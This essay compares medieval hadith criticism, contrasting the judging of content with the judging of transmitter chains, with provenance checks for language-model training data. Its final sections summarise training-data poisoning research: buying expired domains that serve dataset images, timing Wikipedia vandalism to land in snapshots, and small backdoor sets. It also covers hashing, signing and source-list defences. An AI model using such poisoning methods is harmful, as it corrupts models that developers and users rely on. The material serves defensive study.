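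Leading hadith critics of the time would not have wanted rules from him, because he had written against al-Shafi'i, whom they admired, and believed that God had created the Quran, a doctrine they abhorred. The rules became respectable through al-Baqillani, who died in 1013. He was one of the founders of the Ash'ari school, which defended Sunni beliefs using the rationalists' style of argument. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, the critic who had examined the report about a marriage guardian, drew on al-Baqillani for his manual of hadith criticism, including its rules for recognising a false report. Two later scholars, Ibn Hajar and al-Suyuti, recorded that he had done so.

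Hadith scholars had adopted rules from the rationalists they had opposed for two centuries. In *The Rules of Historical-Scriptural Criticism*, Brown (2012) argues that this left a strong tension in Sunni hadith criticism from the eleventh century onwards.

### Al-Khatib's four marks

Al-Khatib thought that most hadiths needed study before anyone could judge them, but that a critic could recognise some as false immediately. He gave four marks of such a report.

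The report may contradict reason. Al-Khatib's example is a statement that there is no Creator. Many theologians of his time thought that reason could prove God's existence, though denying it is not self-contradictory in the way that a square circle is. The twentieth-century Moroccan scholar Abdallah al-Ghumari read the rule more narrowly, as covering only logical impossibilities such as denying that one is half of two, according to *Paper Review* (tahawi, 2016), an online review of a longer article by Brown on the same subject. On that reading the rule is very safe but would catch almost nothing, since few forgers have any reason to attribute a logical impossibility to the Prophet. It would not catch the argument between Adam and Moses.

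Al-Khatib also counts a report as false if it contradicts the Quran, a widely established practice of the Prophet or a report that the Muslim community agrees is authentic. In 1180, students at the Nizamiyya college in Baghdad argued about a hadith that a child born of illicit sex will not enter heaven. Some of the jurists present insisted that it was a forgery because it contradicted the Quranic principle that nobody bears another person's burden. Other scholars found readings of the hadith that removed the conflict.

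The third mark concerns knowledge that every Muslim needs. Al-Khatib held that God would not let such knowledge depend on an uncertain route. A hypothetical example is a report, known from only one man, that the Prophet had made a sixth daily prayer compulsory. The rule also makes sense without the belief about God, because the Prophet would presumably have told more than one person about a new daily duty for everybody.

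Finally, a report is false if it describes an unmistakable public event that many people would have reported but did not. Al-Khatib applied this rule to a story about two famous grammarians, al-Kisa'i and Sibawayh, who asked some of the caliph's Bedouin guards to settle a dispute between them. Some people accused al-Kisa'i of arranging the verdict with the guards beforehand. Al-Khatib dismissed the accusation because the caliph, the vizier and the people of Baghdad would have found out about such a plot. His argument is not very convincing, because people who rig a contest usually try to hide it.

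The rule is hard to apply to hadiths as well, because it does not specify how remarkable an event has to be. Someone who applied it strictly might reject the saying about intentions, because only Alqama passed on what Umar supposedly said from the pulpit. A defender of the saying could answer that a sentence in a sermon is not the kind of event that everybody reports.

The story of the grammarians is not a hadith, and Brown found no case in which al-Khatib used any of the four marks to reject one, either in the manual that lists them or in his history of Baghdad, which identifies many forgeries. In the history, al-Khatib called the saying that Ali is the gate of the city of knowledge a lie, but gave no objection to its meaning. Elsewhere in the book he used transmitters' dates of death to show that they could not have met. He may have had the marks in mind without mentioning them, but they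 look more like theory copied from al-Baqillani than a description of how he worked.

### Ibn al-Jawzi and Ibn al-Qayyim

Later scholars used content tests openly. Ibn al-Jawzi, who died in 1201, compiled one of the most famous books of forged hadiths. He gave a full chain for each hadith and relied heavily on what earlier critics had written about the transmitters, but he also objected to what some hadiths said. He dismissed the hadith about the child born of illicit sex, saying that no version was authentic and that it violated the principle that no one bears another's burden.

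Ibn al-Qayyim, who died in 1350, tried to identify forged hadiths without examining their chains of transmitters. Someone had asked him whether there was a rule for doing this. His answer takes up most of his *al-Manar al-munif* (2019 edition), and the book's modern editor counts nineteen marks of forgery in it. Brown calls the work the first book of forgeries based solely on content criticism.

One mark of forgery is that experience contradicts the report. Ibn al-Qayyim applied this test to a hadith according to which a statement is true if the speaker sneezes after making it. Earlier critics had called the hadith a lie or noted that it lacked corroboration. Ibn al-Qayyim pointed out that plenty of people have lied while sneezing. This is about as good as a content test can be, because the claim covers every sneeze, so a single lie refutes it, and anyone can check. Even so, a few scholars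 defended the hadith on the theory that a sneeze puts the soul in touch with heaven.

His example of contradiction with the Quran was a hadith that the world will last seven thousand years and that "we are in the seventh thousand". He wrote that if this were true, everyone would know that the Resurrection was 251 years away, whereas according to the Quran only God knows when it will come. He was therefore writing in the Islamic year 749 (1348–49), 251 years before the year 1000. That year ended in 1592 without the Resurrection, so a modern reader can also reject the hadith from experience.

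Ibn al-Qayyim distrusted any hadith that attached a date to a prediction. One of his examples is a saying that the signs of the Day of Judgement will come after the year 200, which fell in 815–16. Al-Bukhari had rejected it because the year had passed without any signs. Ibn al-Qayyim's rule lets a critic reject such a saying before its date arrives, but it could also reject a genuine hadith. The Mu'tazilites mocked a hadith that nobody would be left on earth in the year 100, pointing out that the world had more people in it than ever. But if the Prophet meant only the people then alive, he was making an unremarkable comment about how long people live.

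Feeble language was another mark of forgery. Ibn al-Salah mentioned it in the thirteenth century, and Ibn Arraq added it to al-Khatib's list in the sixteenth. Critics reasoned that the Prophet would not have spoken clumsily or absurdly. Applying this test takes a good ear for language, and tahawi reports Brown's view that scholars acquired one through long exposure to hadiths. But transmitters often shaped the wording of what they passed on, so clumsy language may come from one of them, and the test can miss a talented forger who writes well.

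Several of the nineteen marks are lists of suspicious subjects. Ibn al-Qayyim rejected every hadith in which the Prophet calls his wife Aisha by the nickname Humayra, such as one that warns her not to eat clay. He also distrusted all hadiths about reason. This rule has an advantage over transmitter criticism, because a critic who followed it would have rejected the notebook of invented hadiths praising reason, whatever chains of transmission people supplied for them.

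But probably no one could have written such rules without transmitter criticism. According to the editor, most of the hadiths in the book come from Ibn al-Jawzi's collection, and Ibn al-Qayyim's answer in effect tries to reduce that collection to rules. He was generalising from reports that earlier critics had condemned, often because of their chains. Olmo 3's quality classifier also learned from examples that people had sorted beforehand. In both cases the rule can be no better than the sorting, and it will misjudge a good document that resembles the bad ones.

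Ibn al-Qayyim used judgment in applying his rules. His first mark of forgery is wild exaggeration, yet the same book opens with a hadith that a prayer said after cleaning one's teeth is better than seventy said without. He first examined the chain of transmission. The best-known version came from Ibn Ishaq, who wrote only that al-Zuhri "mentioned" it and probably had not heard it from him. Another came from a weak transmitter, who may have been Ibn Ishaq's real source. Ibn al-Qayyim concluded that the evidence was poor, but he saw nothing absurd in the number. He argued that a small act done with full attention can please God more than a large one done carelessly. Another reader could easily have rejected the hadith as an exaggeration without examining the chain.

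### What a critic needs besides the text

Most of these marks require the critic to know something that the text does not contain, so content criticism does not necessarily mean looking at the text alone.

| Mark | What the critic needs besides the text |
|---|---|
| Contradicts reason | Nothing, if the text contradicts itself; otherwise a view of what is possible |
| Contradicts the Quran, established practice or consensus | Those sources, and an interpretation of them |
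| Essential knowledge by an uncertain route | The number of people who transmitted it |
| Public event that many would have reported | What other people reported |
| Contradicts experience | Observation of the world |
| Feeble language | Familiarity with how the Prophet spoke |
| Dated prediction | Nothing to spot the date; other hadiths to justify the rule |
| Suspicious name or subject | Nothing to spot it; earlier judgements to justify the rule |

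Two of al-Khatib's four marks therefore depend on transmission. A critic has to find out who reported something to tell that essential knowledge arrived by an uncertain route, or that only one person reported a public event. These rules closely resemble corroboration, even though al-Khatib lists them among the signs that a report is false on its face.

Self-contradiction is the mark of forgery that comes closest to being detectable from the text alone, but a critic can still misjudge it. The Mu'tazilites complained about a hadith "whose beginning is spoiled by its end". In it, the Prophet tells people who wake up to wash their hands before dipping them in the water container, because they do not know where their hands have spent the night. The Mu'tazilites thought this absurd, since everyone knows where their own hands have been. Ibn Qutayba was surely right to answer with an ordinary fact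 about sleep, that people may touch themselves without knowing it and then dirty the water.

Marks that a critic can spot in the text alone are also the easiest for a forger to avoid. A forger who had read Ibn al-Qayyim could leave out the date and call Aisha by her proper name. Changing the Quran, or finding many witnesses to something that never happened, would be much harder.

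## Evidence that hadith critics used both tests

Sunni hadith scholars took their written rules for judging content from the rationalists in the eleventh century. The Hungarian orientalist Ignaz Goldziher concluded in 1889–90 that earlier critics had examined only chains of transmission. He wrote that Muslim critics had "no feeling for even the crudest anachronisms" provided that the chain was correct. In his account, no critic could argue that a text's absurdity made its chain doubtful. He suggested that belief in prophecy encouraged this attitude, because a Prophet who knew the future could have mentioned things that did not yet exist. Later Western historians, including Schacht and Juynboll, largely agreed with him.

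In the twentieth century, Muslims also argued about whether hadith critics had judged content. According to *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents* (2020), this became a proxy for a wider dispute over whether the Islamic tradition needed reform. Reformers treated the lack of content criticism as a sign that traditional scholars were irrational, and defenders of the tradition looked for cases in which critics had judged a hadith by its text.

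Brown thought the defenders had looked in the wrong centuries. Some cited Aisha, who rejected a report that the dead suffer when their families mourn them, because it contradicted the Quran. But nearly all such stories come from ninth-century collections, so they are weak evidence for the seventh century, and they do not show how ninth-century critics worked. Other defenders cited al-Khatib or Ibn al-Qayyim, who lived too late. Refuting Goldziher required examples of ninth- and tenth-century critics openly rejecting hadiths because of their meaning. Brown found fifteen, from six critics.

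### Coins, lentils and five quarters

One of the clearest examples is in al-Bukhari's entry on Abu Bahr, an eighth-century transmitter. Al-Bukhari quotes an older scholar, Sulayman ibn Harb, who accused Abu Bahr of selling alcohol and of transmitting a hadith in which the Prophet forbids people to break up Muslim coins in circulation. Sulayman objected that there were no such coins in the Prophet's time and that al-Hajjaj had minted them. Al-Hajjaj was a governor of Iraq who died in 714, more than eighty years after the Prophet. Goldziher thought critics could not see this sort of anachronism. Abu Dawud and Ibn Majah, whose books are among the six main Sunni collections, still included the hadith.

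Al-Bukhari objected to the hadith about signs due after the year 200, citing it as an example of the poor work of Awn ibn Umara, who died about twelve years after that date. The book in which al-Bukhari probably wrote this is lost, and the comment survives because al-Dhahabi quoted it nearly five centuries later. Al-Uqayli, an early tenth-century critic, also noted that al-Bukhari had rejected the hadith, which is evidence of the rejection but not necessarily of the reason for it. Ibn Majah included this hadith as well, and al-Hakim later declared it authentic, although the year 200 was long past by then.

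Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj was more open about criticizing content than most. He wrote a handbook, *Kitab al-tamyiz*, to explain hadith criticism to a junior scholar. The surviving part contains nineteen objections to content, of which Brown reports three. One concerns the value of chapter 112, a short chapter of the Quran. Most of the reliable transmitters reported that the Prophet had called it equal to a third of the Quran. One transmitter, Ibn Wardan, reported that it was equal to a quarter, and that four other chapters were equal to a quarter each. Muslim pointed out that this makes five quarters, and he could not conceive of the report's meaning being correct. He also objected that the better transmitters said a third, and that objection would stand even if religious merit does not have to add up like fractions.

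Even Ibn al-Mubarak, who called the chain part of the religion, once rejected a hadith for its content before asking who had transmitted it. According to the hadith, seventy prophets had declared lentils holy. When someone asked him about it, he replied that not even one prophet had done so, and that lentils are harmful and cause bloating.

The hadith about burning the booty of greedy soldiers is also among the fifteen. Al-Bukhari applied both tests to it. He described its only transmitter, Salih, as a man with unacceptable hadiths, and objected that in the real report from Umar the booty is not burned.

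In another case, al-Juzajani (d. 873) discussed a report that the Prophet performed sixteen optional cycles of prayer every day. Other reports gave twelve or ten. Al-Juzajani anticipated the objection that critics accepted many hadiths from a single transmitter. He answered that the Prophet might say something wise once and only one man might remember it, but his wives and Companions could hardly have been mistaken about a daily habit. This argument is close to al-Khatib's rule about public events, but al-Juzajani wrote it more than a century before al-Baqillani made such rules respectable. Hadith critics could evidently reason this way without taking their rules from a list.

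These objections were not always good. In one report, the caliph Umar asks a Companion whether the Prophet had named Umar as a hypocrite, someone who only pretended to be a Muslim. The ninth-century critic al-Fasawi called this impossible, because Umar had fought at the battle of Badr and the Quran promised salvation to those who had. A modern historian might draw the opposite conclusion, since later Muslims had little reason to invent such an embarrassing question. Ibn Hibban rejected a report that the Prophet had told a wounded man to get a gold tooth, because the Prophet had forbidden men to wear gold. Al-Dhahabi and Ibn Hajar disagreed, saying the ban did not cover false teeth.

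Most of the examples also depend on transmission. In twelve of the fifteen, the critic compares the suspect report with other reports he already accepts. Only the objections about coins, signs and lentils rely entirely on history or experience. Al-Bukhari could use Umar's real words about booty against Salih only because he trusted whoever had passed them on.

The fifteen examples refute Goldziher's claim as he stated it, but they do not show that content criticism was common. Brown describes open examples as very rare and accepts that even the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim contain many anachronistic reports.

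### How a bad text becomes a bad chain

In all but two of the examples, the critic also found fault with the chain or a transmitter. Brown thinks this explains why content criticism is so hard to find. Hadith scholars had insisted, against the rationalists, that a sound chain guarantees a sound report. If they admitted that a perfect chain could carry a false text, as al-Jubba'i claimed, they would have no reason to trust any chain. But they still wanted to reject some texts, and they could do so by turning the principle around:

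- If the chain is sound, the text is sound.
- This text is not sound.
- Therefore the chain is not sound.

The argument is logically valid, and Ibn al-Salah later explicitly stated its conclusion that an unsound text cannot have a sound chain, so the chain must contain a fault nobody has noticed. A critic who reasoned this way could write that a transmitter was weak without saying what had made him suspicious.

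However, the argument does not show which person in a chain of four made the mistake, so the critic still has to decide. Al-Bukhari once avoided the choice. He rejected a hadith that promises forgiveness to anyone who begins the pilgrimage to Mecca from Jerusalem, because the Prophet had set other starting points, but he did not criticise the man in whose entry he discussed it.

The same evidence can also be counted twice. Suppose a critic calls a transmitter weak because of one strange hadith, and a later scholar rejects that hadith because the transmitter is weak. The hadith now seems to have failed two tests, but both verdicts depend on the first critic's opinion of its meaning.

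Some of al-Bukhari's verdicts on chains could have started this way. He rejected the hadith about the child born of illicit sex because its chain had two gaps, whereas later scholars objected to its meaning. He also attributed "God created the earth on Saturday" to Ka'b al-Ahbar, an early convert from Judaism, rather than to the Prophet. From the fourteenth century, scholars objected that this hadith seems to require a seventh day of creation, while the Quran gives six. Al-Bukhari may have had the same objections to both hadiths, or he may simply have noticed two gaps and a misattribution. Muslim saw nothing wrong with the hadith about Saturday and included it in his main collection.

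The critics' vocabulary makes their reasons even harder to recover. They often called a hadith *munkar* ("not accepted"), which could mean that a reliable report had only one chain, that one version was unreliable although good versions existed, or that the whole hadith was forged. Abu Hatim al-Razi, a ninth-century critic, used the word for one version of the hadith about intentions, a hadith that Muslims generally accept. Al-Bukhari used it for a hadith in which the Prophet calls himself the abode of wisdom and Ali its door. He may have objected to its support for Shi'ites, or only to that particular chain.

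Brown argues that this vagueness suited hadith critics because it let them reject a text for its meaning without conceding anything to the rationalists. He even says they consciously manufactured the appearance of caring only about chains. The evidence for a deliberate disguise is weaker than the evidence that they judged content. Ibn Adi, a tenth-century critic, described one man's hadiths as *munkar* in either the chain or the text, so he was willing to mention texts openly. Al-Shafi'i also wrote openly that scholars judge hadiths by their transmitters except in a few cases, such as when someone reports a thing that could not be so.

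### The overlap between early and late books

Brown also tried to estimate how much content criticism influenced verdicts on chains. In their books about weak transmitters, early critics listed hadiths as examples of each transmitter's bad work. If these critics had often objected to content without mentioning it, many of the hadiths in later books of forgeries should already appear in the early ones.

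For three of the later books, Brown took a sample and looked for each hadith in works by six early critics, including al-Bukhari, Ibn Hibban and Ibn Adi. For Ibn al-Jawzi, he used the full chains to see which hadiths came directly from books on weak transmitters.

| Later book by | What Brown checked | Share found in the early books |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Maqdisi (d. 1113) | 100 of 1,119 hadiths | 95% |
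| Al-Jawzaqani (d. 1148–9) | 73 hadiths he called forged | 45% |
| Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201) | Rejected hadiths in the first volume | 44%, counting only direct borrowing |
| Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) | 50 hadiths | 62% |

Al-Jawzaqani's lower figure is not surprising, because he was a fierce opponent of Shi'ism who rejected material that most Sunnis accepted. The figure for al-Maqdisi needs some caution. Brown calls the sample random, but it consists of three unbroken runs of entries, mostly the first 81 hadiths in the book, and neighbouring entries may well share a source. A properly random sample would probably still give a high figure, though perhaps not 95%.

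The overlap may exist because later authors copied from earlier ones. Al-Maqdisi knew Ibn Adi's book well, since he compiled a digest of all the hadiths in it. But copying would only explain where al-Maqdisi found the forgeries he listed, not why Ibn Adi had included them.

Brown considers a version of this objection, that later scholars felt free to attack a hadith's content only if an earlier critic had already condemned its chain. He replies that they also criticised hadiths from respected collections, such as those of Ibn Hanbal and al-Tirmidhi, and occasionally even from al-Bukhari and Muslim. Al-Dhahabi rejected a hadith in praise of Ali while admitting that he knew of no criticism of it. This shows that later critics were willing to judge content without an earlier critic's verdict to rely on, but not what the earlier critics were thinking.

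The overlap could also arise if early critics had ignored meaning. Someone who invents hadiths is likely to get a bad reputation and to produce some odd texts. A critic who looked only at reputations would list that person's hadiths, and a later critic who looked only at texts would object to many of the same ones.

The four figures also support one another less than they seem to. Ibn al-Qayyim drew mostly on Ibn al-Jawzi, who had taken many of his hadiths from the books on weak transmitters, so their figures are no more independent than two chains that share a transmitter.

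The most important omission is a comparison with hadiths that later scholars accepted. If 60% of accepted hadiths also appeared, in some version, in the early books on transmitters and defects, Ibn al-Qayyim's 62% would mean almost nothing. If the figure were 5%, the overlap would be impressive, but it would still show only that early and late critics had reached the same verdicts. Brown acknowledges that his inference assumes critics in different centuries objected to much the same things. A better test would take early hadiths with equally good chains and check whether critics condemned those with strange content more often than the ordinary ones.

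Brown concludes that content criticism may have been more the rule than the exception. His best argument, which does not depend on the figures, is that critics who noticed that the Prophet could not have mentioned certain coins would have found it hard not to notice similar problems in the rest of their work. This is plausible for Sulayman ibn Harb or al-Juzajani, but harder to claim for the scholars who did not reject the same hadith.

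### Comparing the wording with the chains

In the 1990s the historians Motzki, Gregor Schoeler and Andreas Görke developed another way to use the two parts of a hadith together, called isnad-cum-matn analysis, which means analysing the chain along with the text. Historians have since used it on many subjects, and *Introduction to isnād-cum-matn Methodology* (2025) applies it to reports about the early history of the Quran. The historian compares wordings and does not have to decide whether the story is believable, so the method is not content criticism.

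The method relies on the way people repeat what they hear. Students who learn a story by ear tell it in their own words, and their own students pick up those words. If the chains are genuine, versions that passed through the same student should resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The historian checks this in five steps:

1. Collect every surviving version of the report, with its chain.
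2. Draw all the chains on one diagram and find the common link, along with any of his students at whom several later chains meet.
3. Compare the texts and group those that share particular words or details.
4. Check whether the groups of texts match the branches of the diagram.
5. If they match, attribute whatever the branches have in common to the common link, and date the report to his lifetime.

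In this invented example, six books contain a story about a judge. The chains all go back through three students to their teacher Yunus, who died in 760.

| Yunus's student | Text in one book | Text in another book |
|---|---|---|
| Bakr | The judge gave a traveller a loaf and a blanket. | The judge gave a traveller a loaf and a warm blanket. |
| Dawud | The judge gave a traveller bread and refused payment. | The judge gave a traveller bread and would not take payment. |
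| Sa'd | The judge of Basra fed a traveller. | The judge of Basra fed a hungry traveller. |

The blanket appears only in the versions from Bakr, the payment only in those from Dawud, and Basra only in those from Sa'd. The texts therefore fall into the same groups as the chains. All six versions have a judge who feeds a traveller, so the historian concludes that Yunus told such a story and dates it to 760 or earlier. Bakr probably added the blanket, because it is less likely that Dawud and Sa'd both left it out.

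Suppose a seventh version turns up, with a chain that avoids Yunus and goes back to his teacher by another route. If the judge in this version also hands out a loaf and a blanket, someone has probably taken Bakr's text and given it a new chain. A critic who only counted chains might mistake it for corroboration. By comparing the wording, a historian can detect the forged chain without having an opinion on the report's subject.

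The method can also fail to produce a date. If blankets, payments and Basra turned up in all three branches without any pattern, the historian could not tell what Yunus had said, or whether he had said anything. The usual ways of dating hadiths from their chains also assume that nobody accidentally wrote down the wrong name, as *Verifying Source Citations in the Hadith Literature* (2019) points out. If a copyist wrote "Dawud" for "Bakr", a blanket would appear in the wrong branch. The study introduces statistical methods that can find and correct some of these errors in a digital collection too large to check by hand.

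### The story of Abu Qatada's cat

Motzki used the method in 1998 to study a hadith about whether a cat makes water impure. In most versions, a Companion called Abu Qatada is about to wash for prayer when a cat appears. He tilts the vessel so the cat can drink. When someone expresses surprise, Abu Qatada cites the Prophet, who in several versions says that cats are not impure.

Motzki concluded that three people had each spread a version of this story: Ishaq ibn Abd Allah (died around 750), Ikrima (died around 724) and Abu Qatada's son Abd Allah (died 713 or 714). All three versions concerned Abu Qatada, so Motzki traced the story back to him. Abu Qatada died in 673 or 674, only about forty years after the Prophet.

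Little, in *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah’s Marital Age*, re-examined the same evidence and disagreed. Motzki's case for the son had rested mainly on two versions. He thought they differed too much for one to be a copy of the other but had too much in common to be unrelated, so he attributed both to the son, whom both chains named. Little found that each was closer to some of Ishaq's versions than to the other. One had nearly the same account of the tilting, drinking and washing as Ishaq's, and the other had nearly the same quotation from the Prophet. We would expect this if people had borrowed Ishaq's story and put the son's name in the chain.

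Little was also suspicious of how well the supposed witnesses agreed. Abu Qatada's son, the son's wife and another man all tell the story in the same order, and nearly every version uses the same verb for tilting the vessel. Motzki attributed this agreement to their having seen the same event. But people who describe something from memory seldom choose the same minor detail and the same word for it, so it seems more likely that all these accounts come from one story.

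Ikrima's version does not mention the Prophet and can be read as a description of what Abu Qatada used to do. Little thinks it highly plausible that Ishaq's longer story is an improved version of this one. If so, the Prophet's ruling entered the story after Ikrima, and its earliest secure date is in Ishaq's lifetime, not Abu Qatada's. The two historians used the same method on largely the same texts, but their dates for the ruling differ by more than seventy years.

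### Dating a report and believing it

More broadly, Little complains that Motzki never explained how different two texts have to be before a historian can call them independent. Sometimes Motzki merely asserted that the texts differed too much for one to have been copied from the other. Christopher Melchert, who supervised Little's thesis, has wondered whether any result could have proved Motzki wrong. When two people quoted the same man, Motzki took matching wording as evidence of a common source and different wording as evidence that they had not copied each other.

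Melchert also objects that the method requires people to be both careless and careful. Bakr has to be careless enough to add a blanket, while his students are careful enough to keep it. Melchert's more serious objection is that Bakr could have made up the whole story and attributed it to Yunus. If Dawud and Sa'd then heard it from Bakr, changed it in their own ways and claimed to have heard it directly from Yunus, the table would look exactly the same, even though Yunus had nothing to do with the story.

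Little answers the first objection by pointing to a change around 800, when scholars came to accept written notes and transmitters increasingly used exact phrases such as "he told us" where earlier ones had written only "from". Transmission became more precise as a result. Common links and their students mostly worked before this change and paraphrased freely, while later generations preserved what they received.

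As for copying, Little follows the historian Herbert Berg, who argues that widespread forgery should produce many different patterns, whereas texts and chains repeatedly match. This is a reasonable argument about hadiths in general, but it cannot rule out that someone like Bakr was responsible for a particular one. Little therefore accepts someone as a common link only if the versions attributed to that person resemble one another more than they resemble versions attributed to anyone else. The two versions attributed to Abu Qatada's son did not meet this standard.

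Little calls the defence "a pyrrhic victory", because if transmission became more accurate over time, it must have been less accurate earlier. The common link probably changed what he had heard at least as much as his students changed what they heard from him. Historians can often recover the gist of his version, but they usually can't recover anything earlier.

Even a correct date does not show that a report is true. If the method works, it shows that Yunus told a story about a judge. He might have faithfully repeated a witness's account, turned a rumour into a story or made it up, and his students' versions would form the same pattern in each case. Motzki thought common links were usually collectors who had really heard their material from someone, but he conceded that a historian cannot be certain it came from the earlier person their informant named. By the time people usually asked for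 sources, some time after 718, most of those who could have named the earliest ones were dead.

Little's study concerns the hadith that Aisha was a young girl when she married the Prophet. Little collected every available version and reconstructed the wording of a number of common links, most of them active in the middle and later eighth century. This method could not show which of them had the story first, so Little turned to geographical and historical evidence. Little concludes that all the versions probably derive from Aisha's great-nephew Hisham ibn Urwa, who began circulating the hadith in the Iraqi city of Kufa between 754 and 765, probably in response to attacks on Aisha by early Shi'ites. Others then reworked it or replaced his chain with local ones. Early Sunni critics rejected some of the resulting versions and accepted others, as far as Little can tell without systematically investigating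 where each version came from.

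## Provenance checks for training data

An attacker who knows how a content screen works can keep rewriting a document until it passes. Developers publish much of their filtering software, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker would run it on a text before posting it. Rewriting does not help against a provenance check, because the result does not depend on the wording. To pass a provenance check, the attacker has to take over a website, steal a signing key or get past an editor, all of which are usually harder than producing a fluent paragraph with a language model.

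Knowing a document's origin can also expose a danger that is not visible in its text. For example, a developer who knew which model had written the number sequences in Cloud and colleagues' experiment could have left them out. If a source turns out to be hostile, a developer with good records can find everything that came from it.

Hadith critics gave much the same reasons for asking who had transmitted a saying. But they were investigating people, whereas a web address can change owners.

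### Addresses that change hands

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, with their captions. Publishers distribute datasets this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from those addresses, perhaps years after the publisher saw them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys an expired name controls what appears at the old address.

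The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar list, COYO-700M. They also bought some expired domains, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, the model trained on it misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for evidence of real attacks and found none.

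Their other attack targeted Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot for good. Carlini and colleagues could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour for most articles, and roughly a third of bad edits lasted more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the Wikipedias they studied in other languages. They acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, Souly and colleagues' backdoor used only 250 documents, which would be about 0.004% of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages available to Olmo 3.

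### Hashes and snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as a defence against the first attack. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single letter or pixel produces a different code. The publisher lists each file's code beside its address, and the downloader discards any file that does not match. A match shows that the file has not changed since the publisher made the list, but a file that was already forged by then will also pass the check.

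Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Three others, released after the paper first appeared, did not have them.

One reason for reluctance may be that hash checks reject many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues, who had the original 3.3 million images from a 2018 dataset, found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. Probably very few of the rejected files were attacks, since websites often resize and re-encode images. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

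For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence helps if an edit is subtle enough for the editors to accept.

A dated snapshot shows what a crawler received from an address on a particular day. Common Crawl saves the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain in 2026 cannot change what the archive saved from it in 2019. But the crawler saves whatever the owner chose to publish that day. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no curator who could spot malicious edits.

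Government agencies have since adopted much of this advice. In joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends hashing raw data, signing every revision, and logging changes in a record that nobody can alter. It also advises developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. That is reasonable for Wikipedia, but it is hard to imagine who could verify a crawl of the whole web.

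### Signed credentials

A digital signature links a file's hash to a named signer. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition, maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which record a file's origin and edits. The signer ties this record to the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the result. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) explains that forging such a record is computationally infeasible if the signing method and the certificate issuers are sound. The paper also covers how courts might use these records.

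Cryptographic signing would have stopped some hadith forgers. Amr ibn Ubayd could not have signed with another scholar's key, but he could have signed a false account of where he had heard the report. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid credential is "not proof that the content is true" and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer.

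The more practical problem is that most web text has no signature. Signing is voluntary, and in January 2026 Young and colleagues noted that the standard covered text only in formats such as PDFs and Office documents. Version 2.4 also covers plain text and web pages, according to the PyPI page *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. On a web page, the credential goes in the code, which developers remove when they extract the text, so they would have to check the signature first and store the result.

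A missing signature is also poor evidence of forgery, since honest authors rarely sign their work and anyone can copy a signed text without its signature. A developer who accepted only signed pages would have very little training data.

### Lists of sources

A developer can instead decide which sources to accept. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, was trained on only three: a collection of legal and legislative documents, the Portuguese Wikipedia and a selection from an existing web corpus. Its developers explicitly gave up scale for provenance and had about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a three-hundredth of Olmo 3's training mix. But most of their general text came from the web corpus, so accepting that source meant trusting other people's selection from the web.

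Large developers more often block sources they distrust. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a model for 34 European languages built by the Latvian company Tilde. They examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked spam, pornography and known sources of disinformation. They also blocked Russian sites under EU sanctions, which they describe as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

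Bergmanis and colleagues still found a good deal of propaganda in the Russian text, so they sorted the text into 200 topics and removed those related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of their Russian documents. They did it partly because of where the text came from. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian pages on the subject tend to give one side. But the filter removes documents on a topic regardless of who wrote them, presumably including those by Russians in exile. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance. They did not test the model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filtering achieved.

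Between accepting and blocking a source, a developer can give it more or less weight. *Olmo 3* reports how much text was available from each source and how much went into the training mix:

| Source | Available (billion tokens) | In the mix (billion tokens) | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| Academic documents | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
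| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv, a preprint server | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The developers chose these weights to build a capable model, not to rate the honesty of sources. Mathematical web pages have more than six times the weight of Wikipedia, but that doesn't make them six times as trustworthy. A large weight also makes a source more attractive to an attacker.

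All such lists treat a website as if it had one author. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they scanned, so a newspaper's site can pass the check even though some of its text was written by unknown commenters. A list of domain names also goes out of date when a domain is sold. Approved lists favour sources that are already well known, so the Swedish rabbit breeder in Visokay and colleagues' sample would probably never be included, though few people are better placed to write about Swedish rabbits.

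### Records that survive processing

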